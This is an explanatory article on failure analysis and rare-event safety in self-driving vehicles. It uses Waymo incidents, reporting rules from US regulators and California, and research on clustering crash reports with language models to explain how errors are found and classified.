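# Failure analysis and rare-event safety in self-driving vehicles

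## How a self-driving system works and what counts as a failure

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle in which an automated driving system (ADS), a combination of hardware and software, does all the driving without a human driver's attention. Several companies run such vehicles as taxis with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, recalled 4,488 of them in November 2026, apparently its entire US fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). These systems handle ordinary traffic well and fail mostly in unusual situations, such as a flooded road or a lane closed with cones. Failure analysis means finding such errors, tracing their causes and fixing them. Rare-event safety means preventing rare but serious crashes and showing that a system will hardly ever have one.

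### A junction under police control

In May 2026 a driverless Waymo taxi stopped at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand, after an officer signalled it to stop. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from the taxi's sensors. Once they had passed, the taxi drove into the junction without a signal to go and collided with another car. Waymo found that its software had not kept the officer's command in force while the officer was out of view, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's account of the recall filing, *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* dates the crash to 8 May.

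Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a crash report from Austin, Texas, that very probably describes the same collision. The recorded speed was 8 mph. The taxi slowed to yield to a car that an officer had directed into the junction, and the two cars' front corners collided. Both vehicles needed towing, and Waymo reported no injuries.

Engineers usually divide an ADS into stages, each passing its results to the next. The first stage is sensing, in which cameras supply images, lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar measures distance and speed with radio waves. Many systems also rely on a high-definition map of lanes, signs and signals. Tech Brew quotes Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels driving data, as saying that anything that confounds the sensors or the map is a problem. At the Austin junction, a map could have helped only a little, because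 an officer's gestures override the signs and signals on the map.

Detection software then picks objects out of the sensor data and assigns each one a class, such as car, cyclist or pedestrian. Tracking software links the detections from one moment to the next, so that every object has a position, a speed and a history. Objects often disappear behind other objects, and trackers commonly handle this by carrying the last estimate forward for a while. If the hidden person is an officer directing the car, the car needs both an estimate of where the officer is standing and a record that the officer told it to stop and has not yet told it to go.

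The prediction stage estimates what other road users will do over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. Right-of-way rules are a poor guide when an officer has waved another driver into the junction. Planning software uses these predictions to choose a path and speed for the car, weighing progress against traffic rules and the risk of collision. Control software turns the chosen path into steering, braking and acceleration.

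The later stages could have worked as designed. If the planner's inputs no longer included the stop command and the junction looked clear, driving on was a sensible plan, and the error would be in what the planner received. This is an inference from Waymo's account, and it assumes a system with separate stages.

Some developers now replace several stages with one neural network trained to go from sensor data to a driving path more or less directly. Engineers call this end-to-end learning, and it changes how they investigate an error. With separate stages, an engineer can open the log and check whether the officer was still on the list of tracked objects when the car moved off. A single network may not produce this list, so the engineer may have to change the input, for example by removing the truck or moving the officer, and watch how the driving changes. The usual repair is to add training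 examples, whereas a staged system might need one new rule.

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, speculates in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that end-to-end learning makes repair harder. He grants that it yields sophisticated behaviour with less engineering at the start, but suspects that once a network has learned a bad habit, finding the training data to remove it can take a lot of work. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, told Tech Brew that end-to-end networks give a vehicle more capacity to reason through scenes it has never encountered. Both views could be right, because a network could make fewer errors than a staged system and still be harder to repair after each one.

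### Who is driving, and where

The Austin taxi had no driver who could have caught the error. Whether a vehicle has one depends on its level of automation. The standard scale, from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Three of these levels matter most here.

At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but the human is still driving and must supervise constantly, according to the chart in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021). *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE terms, counts a person as driving if they are expected to pay attention.

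At Level 3, the ADS does all the driving while it is switched on, and a person in the car must be ready to take over when alerted. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, gives the example of a feature that drives in slow, dense traffic on divided highways and alerts the driver in time to take over when the traffic clears. A Level 4 system operates only within set areas or conditions, but there it must handle its own failures and bring the vehicle to a safe stop without anyone taking over. Waymo describes its system as Level 4, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator.

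Those conditions make up the operational design domain (ODD): the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances for which engineers designed the system. A company partly chooses its ODD and can shrink it within a day. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo taxi approached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water it might be unable to cross and drove on at reduced speed, Waymo stated in a defect filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away and nobody was hurt. On the same day Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a raised flood risk, which made the cars less likely to meet deep water but no better at handling it.

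At the police-controlled junction, however, Waymo's crash report lists the car as within its ODD, so the system was supposed to handle that scene.

A Level 4 vehicle in difficulty can request remote assistance or move to a minimal risk condition. Remote assistance is information or advice from a distant human to a driverless vehicle, which continues to drive itself. According to the trade magazine Assembly, the 2021 revision of the SAE definitions separates this from remote driving, where the distant human operates the vehicle. A minimal risk condition is a stable stopped state that the vehicle reaches when it cannot or should not continue. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization, lists the triggers for moving to this state as a failure or the detection of an insufficiency or potentially hazardous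 behaviour. Detection is the weak point, because a car whose software registers an empty junction and no stop command would not be prompted to request help or stay stopped.

### Faults, insufficiencies and harm

A self-driving car can fail even when nothing in it has broken, as may have happened in Austin and on the flooded road. Two standards cover the different kinds of failure. The older one, ISO 26262, deals with faults, such as a sensor that stops working or a programming mistake that makes the software depart from its intended function. It assumes that the intended function is itself safe. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) drops that assumption and covers functional insufficiencies, where everything works as built but the design can't handle the situation.

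*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) divides insufficiencies into those of specification and those of performance (SOTIF abbreviates the standard's title). A specification insufficiency is a gap or error in the written description of what the system should do. A performance insufficiency is a shortfall in the technology, as when a camera cannot pick out a person against low sun. Waymo's account of the Austin crash could fit either. The requirements may not have covered the commands of a hidden officer, or they may have covered them and the software failed to meet them.

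Component faults and performance limits need different remedies. A second camera of the same type protects against the first one failing, but it has the same performance limits, as the software company itemis points out. A single visible error may also have several causes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said its cars drove into freeway construction zones because the system failed to recognise the zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both.

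Faults and insufficiencies are causes. How an event ends is a separate matter, and the same junction can illustrate all the terms.

| Term | What it would look like at the junction |
|---|---|
| Component fault | A lidar unit dies, and the car loses its distance measurements for crossing traffic |
| Insufficiency | Every part works, but the design does not retain a hidden officer's command |
| Error without harm | The car moves off without permission, and nobody is coming |
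| Traffic violation | The car enters against the officer's signal, whether or not it hits anything |
| Crash | The car and another vehicle collide |

One event can fall under several of these terms. A crash can also fall under the last term alone, because it does not prove that the ADS made an error. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB, the child had got out of a car in a queue and entered the road. Federal investigators opened inquiries into the collision. An error can also occur without a crash, as when a Waymo car in Austin broke state law that same month by passing a stopped school bus.

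Koopman argues that a potentially severe event is a safety problem even when it causes no harm, because "getting lucky doesn't scale." For example, whether the taxi's premature start at the junction led to a collision depended on whether another car happened to be coming, which had nothing to do with the quality of the software.

### What "unexpected" means

Koopman defines an edge case as anything that the training data lacks or contains too little of, however common it may be on the road. Companies often use the term to mean something rare when they explain an embarrassing incident. Yellow raincoats are not rare, but Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had trained it on data without rain or construction zones.

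ISO 21448 sorts scenarios differently, by whether the developers know of them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. This gives four areas: known and not hazardous, known and hazardous, unknown and hazardous, and unknown and not hazardous.

The flooded road was known and hazardous from 20 April 2026 at the latest, since Waymo had by then seen a car drive into the water. The hidden officer was presumably unknown and hazardous until the crash in May, then known and hazardous. If the software update that Waymo completed in November works, that scene is now known and not hazardous. An example of the remaining area, unknown and not hazardous, is a pedestrian carrying a disco ball, which Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, described to Tech Brew. Olson said that general-purpose vision software copes fairly well with such sights. A car whose developer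 had never thought of this one would therefore probably drive past without trouble, and nobody would learn that the scenario existed.

The same scene can therefore fall into different categories depending on how the car responds. A flooded road is much more hazardous for a car that slows and continues than for one that stops. The standard is meant to shrink both hazardous areas, the known and the unknown. The unknown area is hard to reduce directly because nobody can list the scenarios in it. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from ASAM, an association that writes standards for vehicle testing, therefore calls for proof of safe behaviour in known scenarios, but for unknown unsafe ones it requires only that the chance of meeting them be sufficiently low.

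An insufficiency can cause no trouble for millions of miles until the car meets a triggering condition, which is a feature of a scene that exposes a weakness in the system and can lead to a hazard. In Austin, the triggering condition was the crossing traffic between the car and the officer. The system could obey an officer and could handle a blocked view, but the combination exposed its weakness. The taxi had obeyed the officer while he or she was visible, and other vehicles routinely block a car's view.

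Koopman gives a similar pair of examples. If a person is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop and then go when the way is clear. If a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. Every training set includes people, poles and signs, but the correct behaviour depends on how the three relate to each other.

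### The long tail

Fifty ordinary features of a street scene can be combined into 19,600 different groups of three. Most of these groups are harmless, and each of the troublesome ones may be very rare. Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together account for much of the remaining risk.

Events that are rare for one car can be common across a large fleet. Suppose 4,500 cars, roughly Waymo's fleet, each drive 100 miles a day, for a total of 450,000 miles. Suppose also that there are 2,000 kinds of odd event and that a car meets each kind once every 20 million miles on average. A single car would meet any particular kind about once every 550 years, but the fleet would meet an odd event of some kind every 10,000 miles, or 45 times a day.

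Suppose the developer drives 20 million test miles before launch and fixes every problem found. If events occur independently at a steady rate, the chance that testing misses a kind of event that occurs on average once in N miles is e^(−M/N), where M is the number of test miles. When M and N are both 20 million, that chance is about 37%. In the right-hand column below, the daily total of odd events is the same, but it is spread over ten times as many kinds, each ten times as rare.

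| Illustrative figures | 2,000 kinds, each once in 20 million miles | 20,000 kinds, each once in 200 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Odd events per day across the fleet | 45 | 45 |
| Share of kinds met in 20 million test miles | 63% | 10% |
| Events per day of kinds never met in testing | 17 | 41 |

Only some of these encounters would trigger an error, and fewer would end in a crash. But the same test programme removes most of the surprises in the first case and hardly any in the second, and a developer cannot easily tell in advance which case the real world resembles.

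The arithmetic also depends on the assumption that a system must learn each kind of event separately. Olson agrees that collecting cases one by one does not work, because there are too many kinds of rare event. He hopes for software that reasons about how people and traffic behave, as a newly licensed teenager does, so that competence in one unusual scene carries over to others. Koopman expects the training problem to remain unsolved for the foreseeable future, and notes that companies already use remote assistants to compensate for it. Olson sells self-driving technology, which gives him a reason to be optimistic. Neither man gives a measurement of how much competence carries over, and without one, nobody can say how many of those 41 daily surprises a better-trained system would handle correctly the first time.

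## Where evidence of failures comes from

Evidence of failures comes from the data a company's cars record, test drivers who take over, collision reports to California, crash reports to NHTSA, and outsiders' cameras and records. The most detailed records are the hardest for anyone outside the company to see. Federal rules gave Waymo five days to report the collision at the police-controlled junction in Austin because both vehicles needed towing. If the taxi had ignored the officer without a collision, no federal crash rule would have applied, and the error might have gone unnoticed in the car's data.

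### The car's own logs

A self-driving car typically logs what its sensors measured, which objects the software detected, what it predicted they would do, the path it selected, and the commands it sent to the steering and brakes. With a full log, an engineer can replay an error stage by stage. Nobody can watch every recording from a large fleet, so developers program triggers that mark short segments for review. Common triggers include hard braking, requests for remote assistance, and conflicting sensor data, such as when lidar measures an obstacle that the camera software does not detect.

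These triggers work best when the car has had some sign of trouble. A car that makes a mistake with high confidence, as the Austin taxi may have done, can fail to set off any of them. *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests of a Prototypical Open-Source Level 4 Autonomous* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in tests of a self-driving van. It counts only the occasions when a person took over, because the system could not detect that it was operating outside its limits. Developers can find some errors that set off no trigger by running recorded drives through newer or slower software and checking where the results differ, but this misses any mistake that both versions make.

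The company holds the logs and decides what to publish. NHTSA can request more data in an investigation, but the public usually sees a short summary, and only after a crash. The logs make those summaries easier to write. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), a notice about crash reporting, estimates that companies will have to update about 4% of their five-day reports on self-driving crashes, compared with 9% for cars with Level 2 driver assistance.

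### Test drivers' interventions

A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving during a test. Companies testing in California have had to list theirs in annual reports, with the date, the type of road, who or what started the switch, and a free-text description. Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, analysed the 14,778 entries for 2022 and 2023 for a US Department of Transportation research centre. Human drivers started 86% of the disengagements, many as a precaution, because companies had told them to take over whenever they had any doubt. Most entries therefore record a person's judgement that something might go wrong, whether or not the software was making an error.

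The descriptions give little detail, and companies reused the same wording so often that the 14,778 entries contained only a few hundred distinct descriptions. Khan and colleagues sorted these by cause and found prediction errors in about 24% of the entries with a known cause, planning errors in 21%, and perception and general system problems in 17% each. But planning errors fell from 30% of entries in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while system problems rose from 11% to 24%. The software probably did not change that much in a year. Apple alone filed 73% of the 2022 entries and 49% of the 2023 entries, so a change in one company's testing or wording could shift the statewide totals.

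The van test covers far fewer events in much more detail. Seegert and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, ran a modified version of the open-source driving software Autoware on a Volkswagen van. Over four days in September 2025, the van made 26 trips on a suburban route that included city streets, a rural road and a stretch of highway. It drove 236 km in automated mode, and people took control 30 times. A reviewer then went through the logs and assigned each event a main cause and a severity level.

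| Main cause | Events | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 12 | The software lost track of an object it had already detected (8) or misread a traffic light (4) |
| Planning | 8 | The van got stuck behind vehicles parked in its lane (6) or did not allow for traffic hidden from view (2) |
| Safety driver | 6 | The driver took over although the van was driving safely and legally |
| Hardware | 3 | The software lost its connection to the vehicle's controls |
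| Localisation | 1 | The van's estimate of its own position drifted by about 2 metres on the highway |

In one of the perception failures, the software lost track of a bus directly ahead, and the planner began to accelerate into the space the bus still occupied. The van passed 312 of 316 traffic lights (98.7%) without a disengagement, but even that high success rate meant one error every 59 km, which is a problem in practice.

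These numbers describe one prototype on one fixed route, and the severity ratings rest on the reviewer's judgement. The rate of disengagements was far higher than commercial developers report. The test is more useful for showing how much the rate depends on which events are counted. Counting all 30 events gives one disengagement every 7.9 km. Excluding the six unnecessary takeovers gives one every 9.8 km. A company that also excluded the six times the van was stuck behind parked vehicles could report one every 13 km.

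According to Khan and colleagues, each company in California had its own definition of a reportable disengagement. Waymo simulated what would have happened without the takeover and left out cases where nothing bad would have happened. Other companies reported nearly every disengagement. Between September 2014 and November 2018, companies recorded 159,840 disengagements over 3.67 million miles, and two companies accounted for about 147,000 of the disengagements.

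Seegert and colleagues note that published analyses of the California data give rates from 0.0002 to 3 disengagements per mile, a 15,000-fold range. Some of that range must reflect real differences in quality. The rest comes from differing definitions of a disengagement, how cautious the test drivers were, and where they drove. City streets accounted for 60% of the 2022 entries and 24% of the 2023 entries. Nobody can separate these effects using the reports alone, so the rates can't be used to rank companies by safety. Ranking companies this way could do harm, because a company could improve its position by telling test drivers to wait longer before taking over.

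This source also ends when a company removes the test driver. The nearest equivalent in a driverless car is a request for remote assistance, which the company records in its logs.

### Collision reports in California

California has a separate form for collisions, which, as of April 2026, manufacturers had to send to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days of any collision on a public road that caused property damage, injury or death. An authorised representative certifies the report under penalty of perjury, and the department posts it online. Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots in 970 California Autonomous Vehicle Crash*, downloaded 970 of these reports, dated from October 2014 to March 2026. They asked an OpenAI language model 25 questions about each report and told it to leave a field blank if it was less than 50% confident.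 They then applied fixed rules to the answers to classify each crash by type.

Rear-end crashes into a stopped self-driving car were the largest group, with 266 reports (27.4%). Conflicts at intersections made up 18.6%, and lane changes or merges 16.1%. Another 21.9% were ambiguous or fitted no category. Only 17 reports were in the category for pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users.

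A self-driving car that is hit from behind is often blameless, but Alam and colleagues point out that it may have braked or stopped lawfully at a moment when the driver behind did not expect it. The report form leaves out too much detail to show whether this happened. The researchers gave each report a coarse score for the share of basic facts available, which averaged 0.97, and a fine score for the share of details available, such as speed, lane and direction of travel, which averaged 0.48. The self-driving car's speed was missing from 76% of the reports and the other party's from 88%. The car would normally have logged its own speed, so the manufacturer probably had the number in many of the cases where the report omitted it.

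A low fine score partly reflects failed searches, because the score includes details that the model had to look up online, such as the type of street and how busy it was. The researchers also had no hand-coded set of reports to check the model's answers against. The extracted descriptions of the vehicles' movements were inconsistent in 71% of the reports, which the researchers attribute to contradictions in the reports, limits of their software and real ambiguity.

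The figures on blame are even weaker evidence. Manufacturers wrote the reports, and they blamed the other road user in 83% of cases and the self-driving car in 14%. Alam and colleagues treat these figures as reported blame, which may differ from what caused the crash. Waymo, Cruise and Zoox filed at least 805 of the 970 reports, over more than eleven years in which the software changed. The percentages therefore describe the history of self-driving cars in California better than they describe any system now on the road.

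### Federal crash reports

The main national source is NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has required named companies to report certain crashes since 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers crashes on public roads in which the ADS was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A test driver taking over just before the crash therefore does not exempt the company from reporting it.

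| Deadline | Self-driving crashes that a company must report |
|---|---|
| Five calendar days after the company learns of the crash | Someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment; a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user; an airbag deploys; or any vehicle needs towing |
| The 15th of the following month | Property damage will probably exceed $1,000; or the damage is smaller, but the self-driving vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object |

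For Level 2 systems, only the five-day rule applies, and towing alone does not trigger it. The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. It also covers crashes in which the self-driving car hit nothing but its steering, braking or other behaviour allegedly contributed. The deadline runs from when the company first receives information about the crash, even if unverified, such as a customer's complaint or a news report. Late, incomplete or false reports can bring civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

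The 2025 revision reduced the paperwork by abolishing an earlier one-day deadline, introducing the $1,000 threshold for minor crashes, shortening the form, and ending most duplicate reports, updates with nothing new and monthly filings from companies with no crashes. In spring 2026 NHTSA received 14 comments on the order, many proposing changes, and decided to leave it unchanged. The agency plans to make the order a permanent regulation. Unless it does, the reporting duty ends in April 2028. Countries that apply the UN regulation on automated driving have separate reporting duties.

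NHTSA designed the $1,000 threshold to filter out many crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary self-driving car, because reports of them had seldom helped its investigations. These were the most common type of crash in the California reports. Any drop in minor rear-end crashes in the federal data after June 2025 may therefore be due entirely to the new threshold. NHTSA accepts that a stationary car can contribute to a crash, and it still receives reports of the more serious crashes of this type.

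In May 2026 NHTSA estimated that companies would report about 5,425 self-driving crashes a year, 2,810 of them under the five-day rule. It expected 3,704 reports a year for Level 2 systems. The lower Level 2 figure does not show that those systems crash less often, because it excludes minor crashes and a carmaker may never hear of a crash in a privately owned car, whereas self-driving operators normally monitor all of theirs. NHTSA also says that companies sometimes labelled a Level 2 system as an ADS, or the reverse, in reports under earlier versions of the order.

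The order does not require companies to report how many miles their vehicles drive. A company with a large fleet will therefore tend to have more reports than a small company whose vehicles drive less safely. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning tool and says it is not meant for like-for-like comparisons between technologies. Comparing the vehicles' crash rates with those of human drivers requires mileage data from other sources.

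### What companies can redact

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, after removing personal details and anything a company has claimed as confidential business information. Companies can make this claim for only three fields: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was within its ODD, and the crash narrative. In the narrative, they must mark the words they want hidden. They must also send NHTSA a supporting letter and a certificate, and the agency can reject the claim.

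The legal argument for redaction is based on commercial secrecy. NHTSA's order cites a 2019 Supreme Court decision, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, which protects commercial information that a business keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. A narrative may reveal how a system reacts to particular situations, and the version field could show competitors how quickly a company updates its software. Hundreds of answers about the ODD, each with a place and time, might reveal where a company thinks its system works, although a single answer reveals little. NHTSA gives no assurance of privacy for the other fields because, it says, police reports and public crash databases already contain similar information.

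Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, commented on the order. NHTSA lists it with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the transport departments of Virginia and Texas among commenters who raised concerns about confidential material or about checking that the public reports are accurate and complete. Anyone doing failure analysis has a strong case against redaction, because the three fields can show what the car did, which software it was running and whether its developers had designed it for that scene. Without them, a reader knows that a crash happened and how bad it was, but little about why. For example, a Berkeley method for finding edge cases in crash narratives cannot be used when the narrative is blank.

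In response to comments, NHTSA said that the law forbids it to share confidential material even with state governments, and that it would continue to review whether it could release more. It declined to ask for details such as signal timing, noting that companies can add them to the narrative, but a company can ask NHTSA to keep that narrative from the public. The agency also rejected independent verification of the reports because it would delay them. Instead, it uses police reports, news coverage and complaints to find crashes that companies have missed, and investigates serious cases itself.

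In the Austin report, Waymo left the narrative and the ODD field visible, so outsiders know that an officer had directed the other car into the junction and that the taxi was supposed to handle the scene. If Waymo had hidden both fields, the public version would have described only a low-speed collision with no injuries.

### Events without a crash

Some of the most informative failures involve no impact, and the crash forms do not cover them. The table shows how the federal and California rules apply to six events in which the ADS is driving and nobody is hurt.

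| Event | Federal crash report | California collision report | Other likely record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars collide at a junction and one needs towing | Within five days | Yes | Police report |
| The self-driving car scrapes a parked van, causing $600 of damage | Monthly | Yes | Complaint from the van's owner |
| Another driver bumps the stationary self-driving car, causing $600 of damage | No | Yes | Insurance claim |
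| The car passes a stopped school bus | No | No | Bus camera or citation |
| The car blocks a fire engine | No | No | Fire department's records |
| The car ignores an officer at an empty junction | No | No | The car's log, if someone looks |

Outsiders' records fill some of these gaps. Many school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing while the bus is stopped with its stop sign out. The footage shows violations whether or not they end in a crash, and the self-driving car's operator doesn't control what is recorded. But it doesn't cover buses without cameras or any other kind of error. In some places the footage also leads to a citation, which goes to the vehicle's owner. Police officers issue citations too, but they witness only some violations and need a legal way to ticket a car with no driver. Bystanders' videos and news reports are even less systematic. A robotaxi that blocks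 a busy city street at noon will probably appear online within the hour, while one that does the same at night in a quiet suburb may not.

For these reasons, a count of public incidents is a poor guide to how often such events occur, but it can be enough to show that a problem exists. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless cars that it had found a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that the agency had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. RTTNews' *U.S. Auto Safety Agency Orders Autonomous Vehicle Developers To Address Emergency Response* (2026) reports that NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that these were not rare edge cases and gave companies until the end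 of July to propose solutions.

Six weeks earlier, NHTSA had declined to make companies report near misses because it would increase their workload. Under the order, an operator still does not have to report that its car blocked an ambulance unless the car also caused a collision. The operator may well have a log showing the ambulance's position and the length of the delay, and could count such cases across its fleet. NHTSA would have to ask for that count, and the public has only the cases that someone else happened to record.

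## Grouping failures into patterns and finding their causes

When engineers collect a few hundred errors from their logs, many of the errors will share a cause. To find the shared causes, they describe each event by its scene and outcome, group similar events, and compare each group's error rate with the overall rate. They then identify the stage of the system that may have caused the error and test that explanation by replaying the log with one thing changed. Outsiders can do only part of this analysis with public crash reports, because calculating an error rate also requires data on uneventful scenes, which the reports leave out.

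### Sorting events by type

A useful description of a failure records the scene separately from the outcome. In the Austin crash, the scene was a police-controlled junction with the officer hidden from view, and the outcome was a low-speed collision. An engineer who sorted only by outcome would group this crash with other low-speed collisions and miss the night when another taxi made the same mistake at an empty junction.

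The simplest way to sort crashes is to use a fixed list of types. NHTSA introduced one in 2007 and revised it in 2019. The list classifies crashes mainly by how the vehicles were moving just beforehand. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios*, applied the revised list to 322 crashes from California's collision reports. They wrote rules that convert the entries on the state's form into a crash type, and the rules identified 24 types with 98.1% accuracy. A fixed list lets researchers compare crashes across years and companies, and with those of human drivers. But the 98.1% measures only how often the rules assigned a crash to the right type. Li and colleagues also found that rear-end crashes were associated with the type of traffic control, the location and the light, but they caution that these correlations don't establish causes.

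A fixed list also has no category for errors that its compilers didn't consider. Human drivers rarely forget a police officer because a truck has passed in front of him, so a list designed for human drivers would probably classify the Austin crash as an ordinary collision between crossing vehicles.

Clustering software forms groups from the data instead. One common method is k-means. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman, 2025) applies it to crash records. The analyst chooses the number of groups, k, and the software places k centre points among the records. It then assigns each record to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its records, repeating these two steps until the groups stop changing.

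A developer with full logs can also cluster learned features. A neural network turns each scene into a long list of numbers, with similar scenes getting similar lists. Software then clusters the lists, which can reveal combinations that nobody had thought to name. However, the similarity may be of the wrong kind. For example, a network trained on images might group all wet streets at night together, whatever the car did there. The k-means algorithm also always returns k groups, even if the data contain no real pattern.

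### Language models as readers

Crash narratives and videos are harder to sort, and researchers have begun to use language models to analyse them. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Performance in Mixed Traffic* (Mahdinia, Griswold and Erz, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, uses two methods to find edge cases in NHTSA's self-driving crash reports. The first uses language models to find high-risk words and phrases in the narratives, as well as narratives that are unusual overall. The second uses the models to extract facts from each narrative into fixed variables, then isolates small sets of unusual crashes with hierarchical clustering, which builds a tree of groups within groups. The edge cases more often involved odd behaviour by the other party, people outside motor vehicles, irregularities in the road, or the ADS disengaging.

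These findings partly follow from the method, because a search for risky phrases and rare combinations will tend to return crashes with odd behaviour. The project plan, UC ITS's *Developing a Comprehensive Dataset and Categorization of Automated Vehicle Crashes*, included a manual review of the narratives and three categories of crash: rare (strong edge cases), complex (weak edge cases) and usual. However, the study's summary gives no counts and no rate of agreement with human readers. Without an agreement rate, it is safer to use the method to choose crashes for closer reading than to count edge cases.

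In *CRASH*, Silva, Yasmin and Shoker (2026) gave 2,168 NHTSA reports to DeepSeek-R1, an open language model, which attributed 69% of the crashes to the automated system. It assigned 1,245 (83%) of these 1,497 system failures to perception. Five researchers from Silva's own group reviewed the model's answers in 50 cases to check them against human judgement.

| Question | Language model correct | Score from always giving the most common answer |
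|---|---|---|
| Did the automated vehicle contribute to the crash? | 86% | 54% |
| Did it respond late? | 84% | 34% |
| What was the primary cause? | 76% | 42% |
| Which part of the system failed? | 46% | 22% |

The scoring was lenient because an answer counted as correct if even one reviewer accepted it. Reviewers agreed only 53% to 67% of the time, depending on the question. In up to 68% of cases, they thought the report contained too little information to identify the part that failed. The figure of 1,245 perception failures therefore deserves little weight.

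The instructions may also have pushed the model towards classifying failures as perception errors. Their only worked example of a system failure was an undetected pedestrian, and they offered codes for perception, planning and control errors but none for prediction, so prediction errors could not be counted separately. Khan and colleagues, who had a category for prediction, found more prediction errors than perception errors in California's disengagement reports, though disengagements are different events from crashes.

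Redaction also limited the sample. When Silva and colleagues removed reports with missing or redacted narratives, the number of Level 2 reports fell from 2,582 to 352, while the number of self-driving reports hardly changed.

Human labels can be wrong too, so when a model disagrees with a label, the mistake may be in the label. According to *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), researchers who automate the reading of police narratives have consistently used official crash codes as the reference, although the narratives also reveal events that the codes under-report.

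A robot's log contains much more than a crash narrative. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, developed a method that extracts failure types from recorded video without a list prepared in advance:

1. Software starts at the moment of failure and works outwards in both directions, keeping a frame only if it differs enough from the last one kept.
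2. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, describes the scene and proposes a cause.
3. A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, sorts the proposed causes into groups several times, with differently worded instructions, and merges the results into one list.
4. The same model assigns each failure to the types on the list and marks any that fit none of them.

Gupta and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated and 30 real robot failures in kitchen tasks, for which experts had recorded the causes. The proposed cause matched the expert's in 76% of the simulated cases and 57% of the real ones. The merged list covered all eight of the experts' failure types. However, o4-mini both formed the groups and judged how well they matched the experts' list, so this match is weaker evidence than a comparison by people would be.

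The researchers also applied the method to 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses involving human drivers, because no public collection of self-driving failure logs was available. The resulting groups, such as rear-end collisions and unsafe lane changes, resembled the US government's crash types, but the researchers had no expert labels to check them against.

Gupta and colleagues' best evidence that the groups are useful comes from a simulated indoor robot. They collected 40,000 extra training samples in places that matched the discovered failure types, such as featureless walls, and the robot's failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. The same number of samples collected uniformly reduced it only to 34%. The groups evidently contained information about where the robot had difficulty, even though the researchers accept that the model's explanations can be plausible and wrong.

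### Comparing a group with the whole

A group of errors may be large only because that kind of scene is common. For example, most errors might happen in daylight because most driving does. The table uses invented numbers for a fleet with 100,000 logged scenes and 500 errors, an overall error rate of 0.5%.

| Invented data | Scenes | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person directing traffic, day | 1,600 | 10 | 0.6% |
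| Person directing traffic, night | 400 | 140 | 35% |
| All other scenes, day | 78,400 | 270 | 0.3% |
| All other scenes, night | 19,600 | 80 | 0.4% |

Scenes with a person directing traffic make up 2% of the total but account for 30% of the errors (150 of 500). Their error rate is 7.5%, 15 times the overall rate. If engineers fixed every error in this group and caused no new ones, the fleet's errors would fall by 30%.

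Splitting the group by time of day shows that almost all the errors involve hand signals at night. The cars handle hand signals in daylight about as well as anything else, and they handle ordinary scenes well at night. The table does not show why hand signals at night are difficult. The cameras may fail to pick out dark gloves, or the software may not recognise an illuminated wand. It is also possible that 120 of the 140 errors happened outside one stadium where the map was out of date, in which case the hand signals had little to do with them.

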